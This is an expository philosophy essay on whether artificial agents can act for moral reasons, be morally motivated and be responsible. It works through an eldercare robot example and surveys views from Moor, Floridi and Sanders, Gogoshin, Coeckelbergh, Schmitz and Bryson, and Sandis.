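# Minimal and rich accounts of moral reasons, motivation and responsibility in artificial agents

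## What is being attributed, and what makes an account minimal or rich

Philosophers have argued for more than thirty years over whether a machine can act morally. Much of the argument is about how much psychology an AI system must have for everyday descriptions of it to be true, such as that it had a reason for what it did, that it wanted something, or that it is to blame. On a minimal account, the system needs little or none. It may be enough, for example, that its behaviour adapts to its surroundings or that a goal guides what it does. On a rich account, the system needs much of the psychology of an adult human being, such as feeling, moral understanding, reflection, or values that it has made its own. The same author may give a minimal account of one description and a rich account of another, for example by holding that acting for a reason takes very little psychology but deserving punishment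 takes a great deal.

### One case and three claims

In *Artificial Moral Agents*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Misselhorn (2022) names eldercare as a setting where machines will face moral decisions, such as how often and how obtrusively to remind someone to take a medicine. This section uses a slightly harder example, in which a robot looks after Ruth, who is eighty-four and lives alone. At eleven at night she asks it for a sleeping tablet. Its log shows that she took one at nine, and a second would endanger her breathing. The robot keeps the drawer shut, tells her why, and leaves a message for the nurse.

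An onlooker might say that the robot acted for a moral reason, meaning that it refused because of the danger to Ruth. The onlooker might also say that it was morally motivated, meaning that Ruth's safety mattered to it for its own sake. Finally, the onlooker might hold the robot responsible, meaning that it deserves credit for this refusal and would deserve blame for a bad one. When we talk about people, we usually make these claims together, but with small changes to the case, some would apply without the others.

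If the robot gives weight to residents' harm only because each incident lowers a rating that the manufacturer has set it to keep high, it still kept the drawer shut because of the danger to Ruth, but it would be odd to call its motive moral. Some philosophers would say that in this version it did not act for a moral reason either, because they set a stricter standard for doing so. In another version, the robot has Ruth's safety as its final aim, but the drawer stays shut tonight because the stock list wrongly shows it as empty. The robot then has a moral motive, but that motive plays no part in keeping the drawer shut.

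An agent can have moral reasons and moral motivation without being responsible, or be responsible while lacking both. A six-year-old who hides her grandmother's tablets because they make her grandmother ill has a moral reason and a kind motive, but few people would hold her to account if she hid the wrong ones. A night nurse who hands over the second tablet because she cannot be bothered to read the chart has neither, and she is to blame for that lack. Misselhorn accepts that some artificial agents act on moral reasons in a functional sense, but she denies that they bear any moral responsibility. She holds that responsibility requires free will and intentionality, which is the capacity of mental states to be about something.

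The word "reason" has two senses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and a moral reason is one that counts morally in favour. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) takes this definition of a normative reason from T. M. Scanlon. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acted. Suppose the robot's log is wrong and the nine o'clock tablet went down the sink. The second tablet would then have done Ruth no harm, so danger was not a normative reason to refuse it, but the supposed danger was still the robot's motivating reason. If instead Ruth has an allergy that nobody has recorded, the allergy is a strong normative reason to keep the drawer shut, even though it is nobody's motivating reason.

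Saying that a system acted for a moral reason makes a claim about its motivating reasons. According to what Misselhorn calls the standard theory, which she traces to David Hume, a reason for acting consists of two mental states, a belief and a "pro-attitude" such as a desire. For example, a woman goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes that the library has it. If this theory is right, a robot without beliefs and desires has no motivating reasons, however well its conduct fits normative reasons.

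### Agents, patients and forms of responsibility

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or harm in a way that matters morally. A newborn is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Semler points out that a machine that acted morally but felt nothing could be an agent without being a patient, if only conscious beings can be patients. That condition is disputed. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if its life cannot go well or badly for it.

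Authors define "moral agent" differently. Semler's own definition is close to the one above, but Semler also quotes Vinit Haksar, who defines moral agents as those we expect to meet the demands of morality, and Gary Watson, who defines them as those who can act competently in moral matters. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, ties the term to being accountable for one's behaviour. Misselhorn uses it far more loosely, for any AI system that recognises the morally relevant aspects of a situation and takes them into account in its decisions.

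*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) defines legal agency as the ability of a legal person to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties by acting. Corporations have this ability whether or not they have inner lives, so a legislature could in principle extend it to Ruth's robot without settling the moral question.

Responsibility comes in at least three forms, and an agent may have one without the others. An agent is responsible in the sense of attributability when its action shows something about it for which others can morally assess it. It is responsible in the sense of answerability when others can fittingly ask it to justify what it did. It is responsible in the sense of accountability when others can fittingly resent, sanction or punish it. (Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whose account of artificial agents appears below, use "accountability"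 for something weaker, which a machine can have without being morally responsible.)

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, illustrate attributability with two people who step on your foot. One does it because somebody pushed her, the other because she wants to hurt you. The pain is the same, but only the second person shows cruelty. You can think her cruel, and disapprove, while doubting that anyone ever deserves punishment.

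### Consciousness and the philosophical zombie

Rich accounts often require consciousness, a word that also has more than one sense. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as when a burn hurts or a square looks a certain way. Some writers reserve "sentience" for those phenomenally conscious states that feel good or bad. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, memory and the control of action, whether or not anything is felt.

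Ignoring the difference makes some views seem to conflict when they don't. The philosopher Neil Levy holds that responsible agency requires consciousness, while Semler argues that moral agency does not. But according to The Philosophers' Magazine's review *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, Levy means by a conscious state one that the mind broadcasts to all its subsystems, including the unconscious ones. That is close to access consciousness, which Semler explicitly says moral agency requires. Semler disagrees with those who also require feeling.

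Philosophers separate the two senses by imagining a zombie, a functional duplicate of a human being that feels nothing. The idea is prominent in the literature largely because of David Chalmers. When a woman puts her hand on a hot stove, she cries out, pulls it back, remembers the stove and warns the children. Her zombie twin does all of this using the same information, but feels no pain. So the twin has access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness.

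Because the zombie keeps every function and lacks only feeling, it can be used to test whether an attribution requires feeling. If Ruth's nurse were a zombie, she would still read the chart, see the danger, refuse the tablet, and explain the refusal as any good nurse would. Someone who says that she refused for a moral reason accepts that acting for a moral reason does not require feeling, but may still doubt that she deserves praise. Those who deny that she acted for a moral reason think that feeling matters to the attribution even when it would not have changed her conduct. Semler tests responsibility in the same way, with a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim.

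A conclusion about the zombie does not apply to machines without further argument. The zombie has every function a human being has, whereas Ruth's robot may have only a few, so the robot could fall short of moral agency for reasons unrelated to feeling. Some philosophers also deny that zombies are possible, because they think experience consists in the right functional organisation, so anything with that organisation also feels. They can still ask which functions a given attribution requires, but they will not accept that the zombie nurse has all the functions and no experience.

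### Moor's four levels

An older scale, published in 2006 by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorts machines by how much ethics there is in them. Moor distinguished its levels in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground or a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor thought such a machine acts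 from ethics, whereas the cash machine only acts in accordance with it. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

A tablet box that beeps at nine o'clock is an ethical-impact agent. A drawer that stays locked for six hours after each dose is an implicit ethical agent. Ruth's robot is an explicit ethical agent if it can weigh the danger to her against her wish to decide for herself, and can do so again when the circumstances change. Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents and left open whether a robot could be a full ethical agent. In response to the worry about praise and punishment, he said only that people could hold a faulty robot causally responsible and repair it.

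The scale is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) assessed its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act. But its levels are less distinct than they look. Moor conceded that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and under his 2007 wording a machine counts as explicit if it merely acts as if it had general principles. Misselhorn doubts that the two lower levels contain agents at all, since whatever is good or bad about a watch or a cash machine comes from its users or designers. She also describes an alternative from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who rate machines separately for autonomy and sensitivity to ethical matters. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and hardly any ethical sensitivity, while the reverse is true of a program that teaches medical ethics.

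The top level of Moor's scale combines consciousness, intentionality and free will, so the scale has no separate level for a machine that has beliefs and desires about right and wrong but feels nothing. Much of the later debate is about such machines.

### Three ways to be minimal

An account can be minimal by requiring fewer capacities, as Floridi and Sanders (2004) do in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. In Fourie's summary, their criteria for agency are interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, none of which is a mental state. Floridi calls this approach "mind-less morality" in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*.

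An account can also be minimal by keeping the capacities that philosophers usually require and arguing that they can exist without feeling. Semler argues that four of these capacities (intentional action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) do not depend on phenomenal consciousness. Semler's test is otherwise strict. Young children, animals, cash machines and simple chatbots all fail it, and Semler describes the criteria of Floridi and Sanders as highly revisionary. Semler claims that a moral agent without feeling is possible but does not say that anyone has built one.

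An account can also be minimal by attributing less. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems, existing or likely to exist soon, can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. They do not claim that such a system deserves punishment or owes anyone a justification, and they leave open whether it has emotions.

An author can require fewer capacities, attribute less, or do both. Floridi does both, since his artificial moral agents need neither mental states nor responsibility. Misselhorn's functional agents have what she calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which function as beliefs and desires but without phenomenal consciousness, and she also withholds responsibility from them. Semler drops the requirement of feeling but still makes the full attribution, including responsibility.

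Disputes about moral machines are therefore often disputes about which kind of minimalism is under discussion. Suppose a critic, using "moral agent" in Himma's sense, says that Ruth's robot is not a moral agent because nobody could fittingly resent or punish it. The critic has not yet contradicted Floridi and Sanders, who do not require a moral agent to be morally responsible and call artificial agents accountable only in their own weaker sense.

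The literature on the "responsibility gap" has the same problem. The supposed gap arises when an AI system causes harm, no designer or user had enough control or knowledge to be responsible for it, and the system is not responsible either. Altehenger and colleagues observe that contributors to this literature have different kinds of responsibility in mind. Robert Sparrow is mainly concerned with whether a machine could deserve punishment, and Maximilian Kiener with who must explain and justify what happened. Altehenger and colleagues accept that blameworthiness in the attributability sense would fill neither gap. It might help if the worry is that nobody is responsible in any important sense.

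Other disagreements remain even once the terms are defined. Carissa Véliz, one of Semler's main opponents, calls algorithms "moral zombies" and holds that a competent moral agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. She and Semler both mean moral agency in the full sense and think it requires responsiveness to moral reasons, but they disagree about whether a being that feels nothing could have such agency.

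## Accounts that require no mental states

In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders noted that moral philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, which human agency produces, such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and famines. They thought that programs acting on their own in computer networks had begun to produce a hybrid of the two. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they described such programs as moral agents without supposing that the programs had minds. Floridi later restated the account and its examples in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*.

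### Levels of abstraction

The account rests on a method for describing things, which Floridi introduces with an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, has noticed that the engine is not original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, talks about fuel consumption and the price of spare parts. They are probably discussing a car, and all three may be right about it, but each describes different features.

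In Floridi's terms, an observable is a variable with a declared range of values and a statement of the feature it represents. For the robot that looks after Ruth, one observable might be the number of hours since her last sleeping tablet. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Anne's level has observables for security, storage and ownership, and Carole's has observables for costs and market value. A level is lower, or more concrete, than another if it includes all of the other's observables and adds more.

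At a given level, a system's state is the set of values its observables have at a moment, and a transition is a change from one state to another. A transition is external if it involves input from or output to the environment, and internal otherwise. The same event can be external at one level and internal at another. When a driver presses the accelerator, the car speeds up in response to an input, but to someone who observes only its speed, the car seems to change state by itself.

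### Three tests and a machine made of matchboxes

Floridi and Sanders set three tests for agency, because defining an agent as anything that affects its surroundings would make earthquakes agents. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change state without directly responding to an interaction. It is adaptive if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. A system that passes all three tests at a given level of abstraction is an agent at that level. A medicine drawer that locks for six hours after each dose and then unlocks by itself could pass the first two tests but fails the third, because nothing that happens to it alters the six-hour rule.

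Floridi's main example is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to learn noughts and crosses. Menace has a matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions from which it may have to move. The beads in each box stand for the legal moves from that position, with a different colour for each move. For each of Menace's moves, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads picked during the game. The operator duplicates those beads after a draw and quadruplicates them after a win. Beads for bad moves gradually disappear from the boxes, until the operator can no longer pick a losing move.

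Whether Menace is an agent depends on what one observes:

| Level | Observables | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board at each turn and the result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tournament | The boards and results of a long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | The games, the contents of every box and the written rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

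Menace is interactive at every level, since it receives its opponent's moves and replies with its own. Floridi also counts it as autonomous at every level. In a single game, for instance, what an observer can see on the board does not determine which move Menace will make.

The verdict on adaptability changes because one game is too short to show any learning. Over a tournament, Menace loses less and less often, so its rule for choosing moves seems to change with experience. But someone who can see inside the boxes finds that the rule never changes: draw a bead from the current box, then update the boxes according to the result. Only the number of beads changes, and at this level the beads are part of the machine's state.

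The same reasoning applies to any program that learns. A neural network is adaptive for a user who sees only its answers improve, but not for an engineer who treats its weights as part of its state and the training procedure as a fixed rule for updating them. Floridi accepts this consequence. He points out that people who use commercial software usually have no access to the code, and he considers a level of abstraction that hides the code appropriate for such software.

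### Good, evil and accountability without a mind

Floridi calls an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent a moral agent if it is capable of such actions. Menace, which plays noughts and crosses in a laboratory, is not a moral agent. An ordinary hospital thermostat fails the tests of autonomy and adaptability even if it receives data about the patients. If it could also regulate its own criteria for operating, it would be an agent, and it could be a moral agent because its actions would affect people's health.

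Floridi uses a threshold function, *f*, to say whether such an agent is good or evil. It takes the current values of all the observables and returns another value, and human beings choose a tolerance, *t*. The agent is morally good if *f* ≤ *t* at all times, and evil if *f* ever exceeds *t*. For the thermostat, *f* is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For a program that filters email, *f* could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, a filter that missorts 15 messages in 1,000 is good and one that missorts 30 is evil.

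"Good" and "evil" mean much less here than they usually do. Floridi uses an example he admits is a little contrived to show how even Menace could be unethical. Suppose Menace plays the opponent in a commercial computer game that will fail in the market if customers win too easily. If Menace is still losing after an agreed number of practice games, it has crossed the threshold and counts as unethical.

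For Ruth's robot, *f* might be the number of sleeping tablets it hands over too soon after the last one, with a tolerance of zero. The robot scores perfectly whether it keeps the drawer shut because of the danger to her or only because the stock list wrongly shows the drawer as empty. Floridi leaves open whether a full moral evaluation should also consider intentions.

Floridi argues that machines belong in the same class as people by asking us to imagine watching a hospital ward through a security camera. H and W both record the patient's condition, adjust the temperature of the room, and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. H then kills the patient, or W cures her. One of the two is a human being and the other is a machine, but we cannot tell which from what we observe. He concludes that anyone who cannot tell them apart should accept that both are moral agents.

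H and W may look alike in the observables we have chosen and still differ in something on which moral agency depends, just as a red jersey and a green one can look the same in a black-and-white photograph. Floridi responds by considering what that difference might be. If it is having goals, we can add goal-directed behaviour to the observables, and both H and W will still meet the test. If it is freedom, both could have acted differently had they chosen differently. If it is having intentions, he replies that we have no guaranteed access to anyone's intentions, and that we need to know about them only when we ask whether an agent is morally responsible.

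The reply about intentions is weaker than it seems. Floridi makes responsibility depend on having the right intentional states, so he must think that we can sometimes find out about them. If we can do so when assigning responsibility, the difficulty of observing them is no reason to drop them as a requirement for moral agency. He needs an independent reason for thinking that something can be a moral agent without being morally responsible.

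Floridi points to cases where we identify the source of good or evil without holding it responsible. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother. Floridi regards him as the source of both evils, and so accountable for them, but not responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person has done good, although for the dog it was a game. Parents correct small children long before the children are responsible for what they do. In Floridi and Sanders's sense, then, to be accountable for a moral good or evil is to be the agent that is its source. Responsibility also requires a suitable state of mind.

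Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a machine. A machine that is accountable in his sense is instead open to correction. He describes three grades of correction, modeled on the treatment of human offenders. People can monitor and modify the machine, disconnect it from the rest of the network, or delete it without a backup. He notes that antivirus programs already offer a similar choice between repairing, quarantining and deleting an infected file.

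The practical case for this sense of accountability is that we may not find a responsible human. Teams write software, managers set its requirements, other companies supply components of uncertain origin, and maintainers change it for years after release. If the program also learns, perhaps nobody intended or foresaw what it did. Floridi wants us to be able to identify the program as the source of the harm, and deal with it, without first finding somebody to blame.

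### Is the choice of level arbitrary?

If Menace counts as an agent when observed over a tournament but not when someone looks inside its boxes, a critic may suspect that the verdict depends only on how the observer chooses to look at it. In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas (2012) argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and concludes that the level at which Floridi and Sanders identify moral agents is too artificial and simple to be a natural characterisation of morality.

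Floridi and Sanders expected the charge of relativism and discussed it in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), where they also distinguished their levels from conceptual schemes and from levels of explanation. Floridi answers that we can compare levels. One may be more informative than another, explain more, or fit the data better, so stating a level is not enough to make it acceptable.

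This answers the charge that any level is acceptable, but it creates a difficulty for Menace. The system level looks best by those standards because it contains all the information of the tournament level and also explains why Menace improves. But there is no agent at the system level. If Ruth's robot started releasing tablets too early, her family might describe it as an agent that had learned a bad habit. The engineer who had to repair it would have the more informative description, but would find only a rule.

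A defender of Floridi and Sanders can reply that the lowest level is not always the one to use. Suppose a neuroscientist could describe Ruth's nurse so completely that all her learning appeared as changes of state under fixed physical laws. The nurse would fail the test of adaptability at that level, but nobody would conclude that she was not an agent. Floridi leaves open whether such a description of a human being is possible. If it is, we must choose the level that suits our purpose, whether we are describing people or machines.

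I think this reply saves the method but doesn't show that moral agency requires no mental states. The nurse remains an agent at the level of ordinary life partly because we take her to have beliefs, aims and reasons, and the three tests mention none of these. Someone who thinks these make her a moral agent can use the method too and choose a richer level of abstraction. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) applies the same method to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents. It also raises the question, which Floridi and Sanders had not explored deeply, of whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour.

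### More than a cause of harm?

A critic might accept everything that Floridi and Sanders say about machines but object to calling them moral agents, since a landslide can cause great harm and we do not call it a moral agent. Brey (2014) offers a more modest term, "moral factor", for any component of a network that has moral implications, and presents his approach as an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts. He allows that some future robots may resemble human moral agents in how they deliberate about morality, but thinks they will probably still lack important features of human agency.

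The three tests exclude landslides and the magnetic strip that holds a knife to the kitchen wall, Floridi's own example of something it would be absurd to call accountable. But a critic can ask why passing the tests should make a moral difference. Floridi compares re-engineering a harmful program to building higher banks along a river that floods. The comparison shows that re-engineering is not punishment, but it also suggests that we could say everything we need to about the program in the terms we use for flood defences.

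In reply, Floridi can point to forms of moral guidance that are neither punishment nor flood defence. Parents tell a toddler not to hit her brother, although she is too young to be responsible. Professional bodies publish standards of conduct, and he argues that most of the guidelines in the Association for Computing Machinery's code would make sense as part of a program's specification. He adds that the world chess federation rates human and machine players on the same scale.

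Adaptability also supports his case, although he does not make the point in these terms. We can retrain a program that has learned to sort email badly, whereas we can't teach a river, and the program may learn the same bad habit again if its users keep rewarding it. Someone responsible for the program therefore needs to know how its dealings with people have changed it, as well as how its makers designed it. This is a good reason to distinguish adaptive systems from other causes of harm, but a weaker reason to call them moral agents. A toddler's parents correct her partly in the hope that she will come to see why hitting is wrong, and neither the three tests nor the threshold requires an agent to be capable of such understanding.

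### Responsibility as compliance with norms

Floridi and Sanders reserve responsibility for beings with minds, but Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that responsibility requires less than philosophers have supposed. She follows P. F. Strawson, who argued in "Freedom and Resentment" that we should understand responsible agents through our practices of holding one another responsible. To find out what responsibility requires, she looks at what those practices pick out and encourage.

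According to Gogoshin, we praise and blame people mainly for their behaviour. We cannot observe other people's reasons. We seldom ask people why they did the right thing, and when we ask why they did wrong, they tend to offer rationalisations. A man who helps his neighbour to impress bystanders gets the same thanks as one who helps out of concern. Even when we say nothing, our failure to blame him signals approval.

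Gogoshin also argues that the practices shape behaviour without directly making people more responsive to moral reasons. A man promises to help a friend move house, then stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the resentment is not what made it wrong. But the resentment hurts, and the wish to avoid being hurt gives the man a non-moral reason to keep his next promise. Gogoshin regards this as conditioning, like the rewards and sanctions through which children learn to behave, and says that in this respect we are programming one another.

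If the practices work that way, the standard for moral responsibility is the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms require. A robot with this capacity would therefore be morally responsible. It would also belong to the moral community, which Strawson views as a community of responsible agents. Gogoshin does not think such a robot would be morally autonomous, which for her means acting directly on moral reasons, but she doubts that many responsible adults are fully autonomous either. Her conclusion depends on whether engineers can put moral norms into a form a machine can follow or learn, a question she leaves to others.

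One might object that conditioning of this kind cannot work on robots because blame does not hurt them. Gogoshin replies that people need such feelings to become reliable, but a machine can become reliable through its design. In her view, the capacity matters, however the agent acquired it. She also answers the objection that a programmed robot cannot be praiseworthy, arguing that someone incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for acting kindly. Finally, she distinguishes between being blameworthy and being someone it makes sense to blame actively, so a robot might be responsible even if resenting or punishing it were always pointless.

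A more basic objection to her account is that behaviour can be our only evidence when we judge people without being all that we judge. A doctor often has only symptoms to go on, but still diagnoses the disease. In the earlier example, the stranger steps on your foot only because somebody pushed her, and your anger at her should go once you know this. If we judged only whether people's conduct fits the norms, it would be hard to explain why such excuses matter so much.

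Gogoshin replies that, although we care about motives and look into them after wrongdoing, what we find affects how we settle punishment and not our initial response. That may be true of the first flash of anger. But we also withdraw blame, and people who went on blaming the stranger after they knew about the push would have misunderstood what blame is for. Gogoshin is right that our practices often fail to detect a person's reasons, but the example suggests that the practices are still aimed at those reasons.

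Gogoshin's standard also has an awkward consequence for people. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to comply with them, and so are not responsible, even though we treat them as if they were. A landlord who has cheated every tenant for thirty years would then be less responsible than an honest one who cheats once. Gogoshin could reply that we are wrong to hold such people responsible. But her argument for responsible robots depends on taking our practices as a guide to what responsibility is, and we confidently blame habitual wrongdoers as a central part of those practices.

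### Judging machines by how they appear

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, also starts from what people do in practice, but he makes no claim about what a machine is really like. He describes the usual theory as requiring a moral agent to have mental states such as consciousness and free will. Since we can never prove that another being has them, we cannot use the theory to tell whether a machine, or even another person, is a moral agent. A court, for example, cannot look inside a defendant's mind, so it reconstructs the crime, imagines the positions of the criminal and the victim, and judges by how the defendant appears.

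Coeckelbergh proposes that we ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to a machine to the extent that it appears to have the capacities of a human moral agent. He compares this to the theatre, where we follow an actor's performance without asking whether the desires and beliefs are real. Virtual responsibility justifies only virtual blame and punishment, so if we scold a robot, it is enough for the robot to appear unhappy.

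He also uses this view to criticise Floridi and Sanders. They hoped to free the idea of agency from its focus on human beings, but he points out that people make systems and decide what counts as a system. He thinks that they and the philosophers they oppose both assume we have access to what is really going on inside a machine, whether they describe it as mental states or system states. He prefers to remain agnostic about what goes on there.

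When Coeckelbergh wrote, he thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent and that none was likely to soon. He said we should blame users and designers until one did. It is easier to imagine a robot appearing to be a moral agent now that programs hold fluent conversations about right and wrong. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, cite growing evidence that people ascribe moral status to AI systems after interacting with them, and that human-like features such as expressions of emotion have an outsize influence.

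They see this as a reason to reject accounts based on appearance. Companies design the interfaces through which people meet AI systems, so a product's moral status could depend on how much its maker spends on advertising. They are arguing against the idea that social perception can make something a moral patient, but the objection applies at least as well to moral agency. A company that had sold Ruth a dangerous robot would have good reason to make it apologise convincingly. Gogoshin mentions the related danger that a machine imitating pain could lure in someone who wanted to help and then harm them.

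Coeckelbergh can reply that he never proposed to accept every appearance. He says there are good and bad ways of ascribing virtual responsibility, and that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others. He also stresses that designers choose how machines appear, so we can criticise their choices. Since a virtual agent receives only virtual blame, Ruth's family could go along with the robot's apology and still sue the company.

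It is less clear what makes one reconstruction more adequate than another. Coeckelbergh has ruled out the natural answer, that it comes closer to what the defendant really knew and intended. He could say instead that a good reconstruction survives further observation and questioning. The robot's apology would then carry little weight if its logs showed that it apologised in the same words whatever had happened. This standard is sensible, but it requires us to investigate how the machine works, and the more thorough the investigation, the less the verdict depends on how the machine appears to the people who deal with it.

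### Can agency be separated from responsibility?

Schmitz and Bryson also reject the distinction that Floridi and Sanders rely on. They write about public offices, which in a democracy must be able to show who answers for each decision. Such offices work by rewarding and penalising the people in them, so Schmitz and Bryson think a moral agent must be a being that penalties can dissuade. People dislike losing money, status and freedom, and nobody can simply switch this dislike off. An engineer can make an AI system respond to incentives, but can just as easily remove the response or erase the system's memory of past penalties. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that an AI system can't be a moral agent, without relying on any claim about whether it is conscious.

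On this view, the corrections that Floridi and Sanders propose have nothing to do with morality. Deleting a harmful program protects people but doesn't deter the program. Schmitz and Bryson see little value in treating fly-swatting as a way of attributing responsibility, or flies as moral agents.

Floridi and Sanders could fairly object to the comparison, because they do not regard deleting a program as attributing responsibility to it. They call the program accountable only in the sense that it is the source of the harm. Schmitz and Bryson accept that the dispute is partly about definitions, since they use "moral agent" for a being that can hold responsibility for its actions. They add that the two accounts agree in practice, because both leave humans to steer and oversee the machines.

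Dissuasion is also a doubtful test of responsibility for individual people. Penalties may not deter a dying man from poisoning his neighbour, but he is still to blame if he does it. In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) defends a functional account of moral agency and argues that a machine could be morally responsible whether or not anyone could punish it. Schmitz and Bryson could answer that their test is meant to identify the kind of being on which an institution can be built. Most people respond to penalties most of the time, which is enough for a public office to function despite occasional exceptions.

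Schmitz and Bryson's practical worry applies whichever definitions one accepts. A benefits office might use a program that wrongly rejects hundreds of claims, then announce that the program was accountable, take it out of service and close the matter. The manager who bought the program without any means of checking its decisions would never have to explain herself. Schmitz and Bryson call such an arrangement an "ethics sink", because responsibility passes to something that cannot bear it. They argue that it results from how people choose to design the technology and the organisation, and that offices can avoid it by keeping clear lines of human accountability and ensuring that staff can verify the program's work.

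On Floridi's account, identifying the program as the source of the harm does not reduce the manager's responsibility, and he insists that those who create artificial agents have responsibilities too. But he also counts it as an advantage of his view that we no longer have to look for a responsible individual every time something goes wrong. That is reasonable if investigators have looked and found nobody at fault. In the benefits office nobody has looked, and calling the program "accountable" makes it easier not to look. Anyone who uses the word in Floridi and Sanders's sense would do well to state each time that it means only that the program was the source of the harm.

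## Beliefs, goals and acting for a reason

If Ruth's medicine drawer stayed shut because damp had swollen the wood, that would explain why she got no second sleeping tablet, but the drawer would have no reason for staying shut. When a nurse refuses to give her the tablet, part of the explanation is that the nurse took the danger to Ruth into account. Floridi and Sanders can call the robot a moral agent without deciding whether its refusal is more like the stuck drawer or the nurse's refusal, but anyone who says the robot acted for a reason has to decide.

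Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why someone behaves in a certain way from the reasons for which they act. If you miss a lecture because you overslept, oversleeping is a reason why you missed it, but you did not miss it for that reason. If you see your doctor because you keep oversleeping, your oversleeping is the consideration you act on. There are reasons why robots behave as they do. Ruth's robot checks the log when someone asks for a tablet because it is programmed to, and it does so at eleven o'clock because she asks then. But a design and a trigger would also explain the behaviour of a timer on the drawer. Sandis asks whether a robot can act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour its action.

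### The belief-desire theory

On the standard theory, a reason for acting pairs a belief with a desire. Donald Davidson gave this theory its best-known modern form. In Fourie's summary, he held that the belief and desire rationalise the action, meaning that they make sense of it from the agent's point of view, and also cause it. The causal requirement matters because people often have more reasons than they act on. Suppose the nurse wants both to protect Ruth and to stay in her chair. Either desire would make sense of her refusal to fetch the tablet. If only the wish to stay seated moved her, she did not refuse because of the danger, even though she knew about it.

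A belief and desire can also cause an action without being the agent's reason for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) retells a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's desire to kill his uncle caused the death, but he did not run the man over for that reason. Defenders of the theory therefore add that the belief and desire must cause the action in the right way. Usually this means that they lead to an intention, which settles what the agent will do and then guides the movement. Louis's case does not meet this condition because no intention guided his swerve.

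A robot could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that calculating the danger to Ruth overheats the processor, and the heat trips a safety lock on the drawer. The calculation caused the drawer to stay shut, but it would have done so even if it had shown that the tablet was safe. For the danger to be the robot's reason, the result of the calculation has to affect whether the drawer stays shut. The robot also needs states that count as beliefs and desires. The later section on motivation discusses what a desire requires. Theories of belief disagree about which machines have beliefs.

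### What it takes to have a belief

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if we can explain and predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs to it. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) gives the example of a laptop that wants to print a document, discovers that the printer has no paper, and bounces an icon in the hope of attracting its owner's attention. According to Daniel Dennett, the theory's leading defender, this description is as literally true of the laptop as it would be of a colleague. Ruth's robot easily meets the interpretationist standard, and so does any chatbot whose answers make sense. Critics object that the theory attributes beliefs to too many things, since we can even explain a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it believes the room is cold.

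Functionalists define a belief by its role. It is an inner state that perception produces and that combines with other beliefs and desires to produce suitable action. Suppose Ruth's robot stores the fact that she took a tablet at nine, and uses this one record to lock the drawer, answer her questions and brief the nurse. The record works much as the nurse's belief does. A drawer on a timer also has a state that depends on the last dose, but that state does only one thing. Language models are harder to judge because nobody writes such records into them. Researchers have to find out whether the state that leads a model to call a tablet dangerous also guides what it does about tablets.

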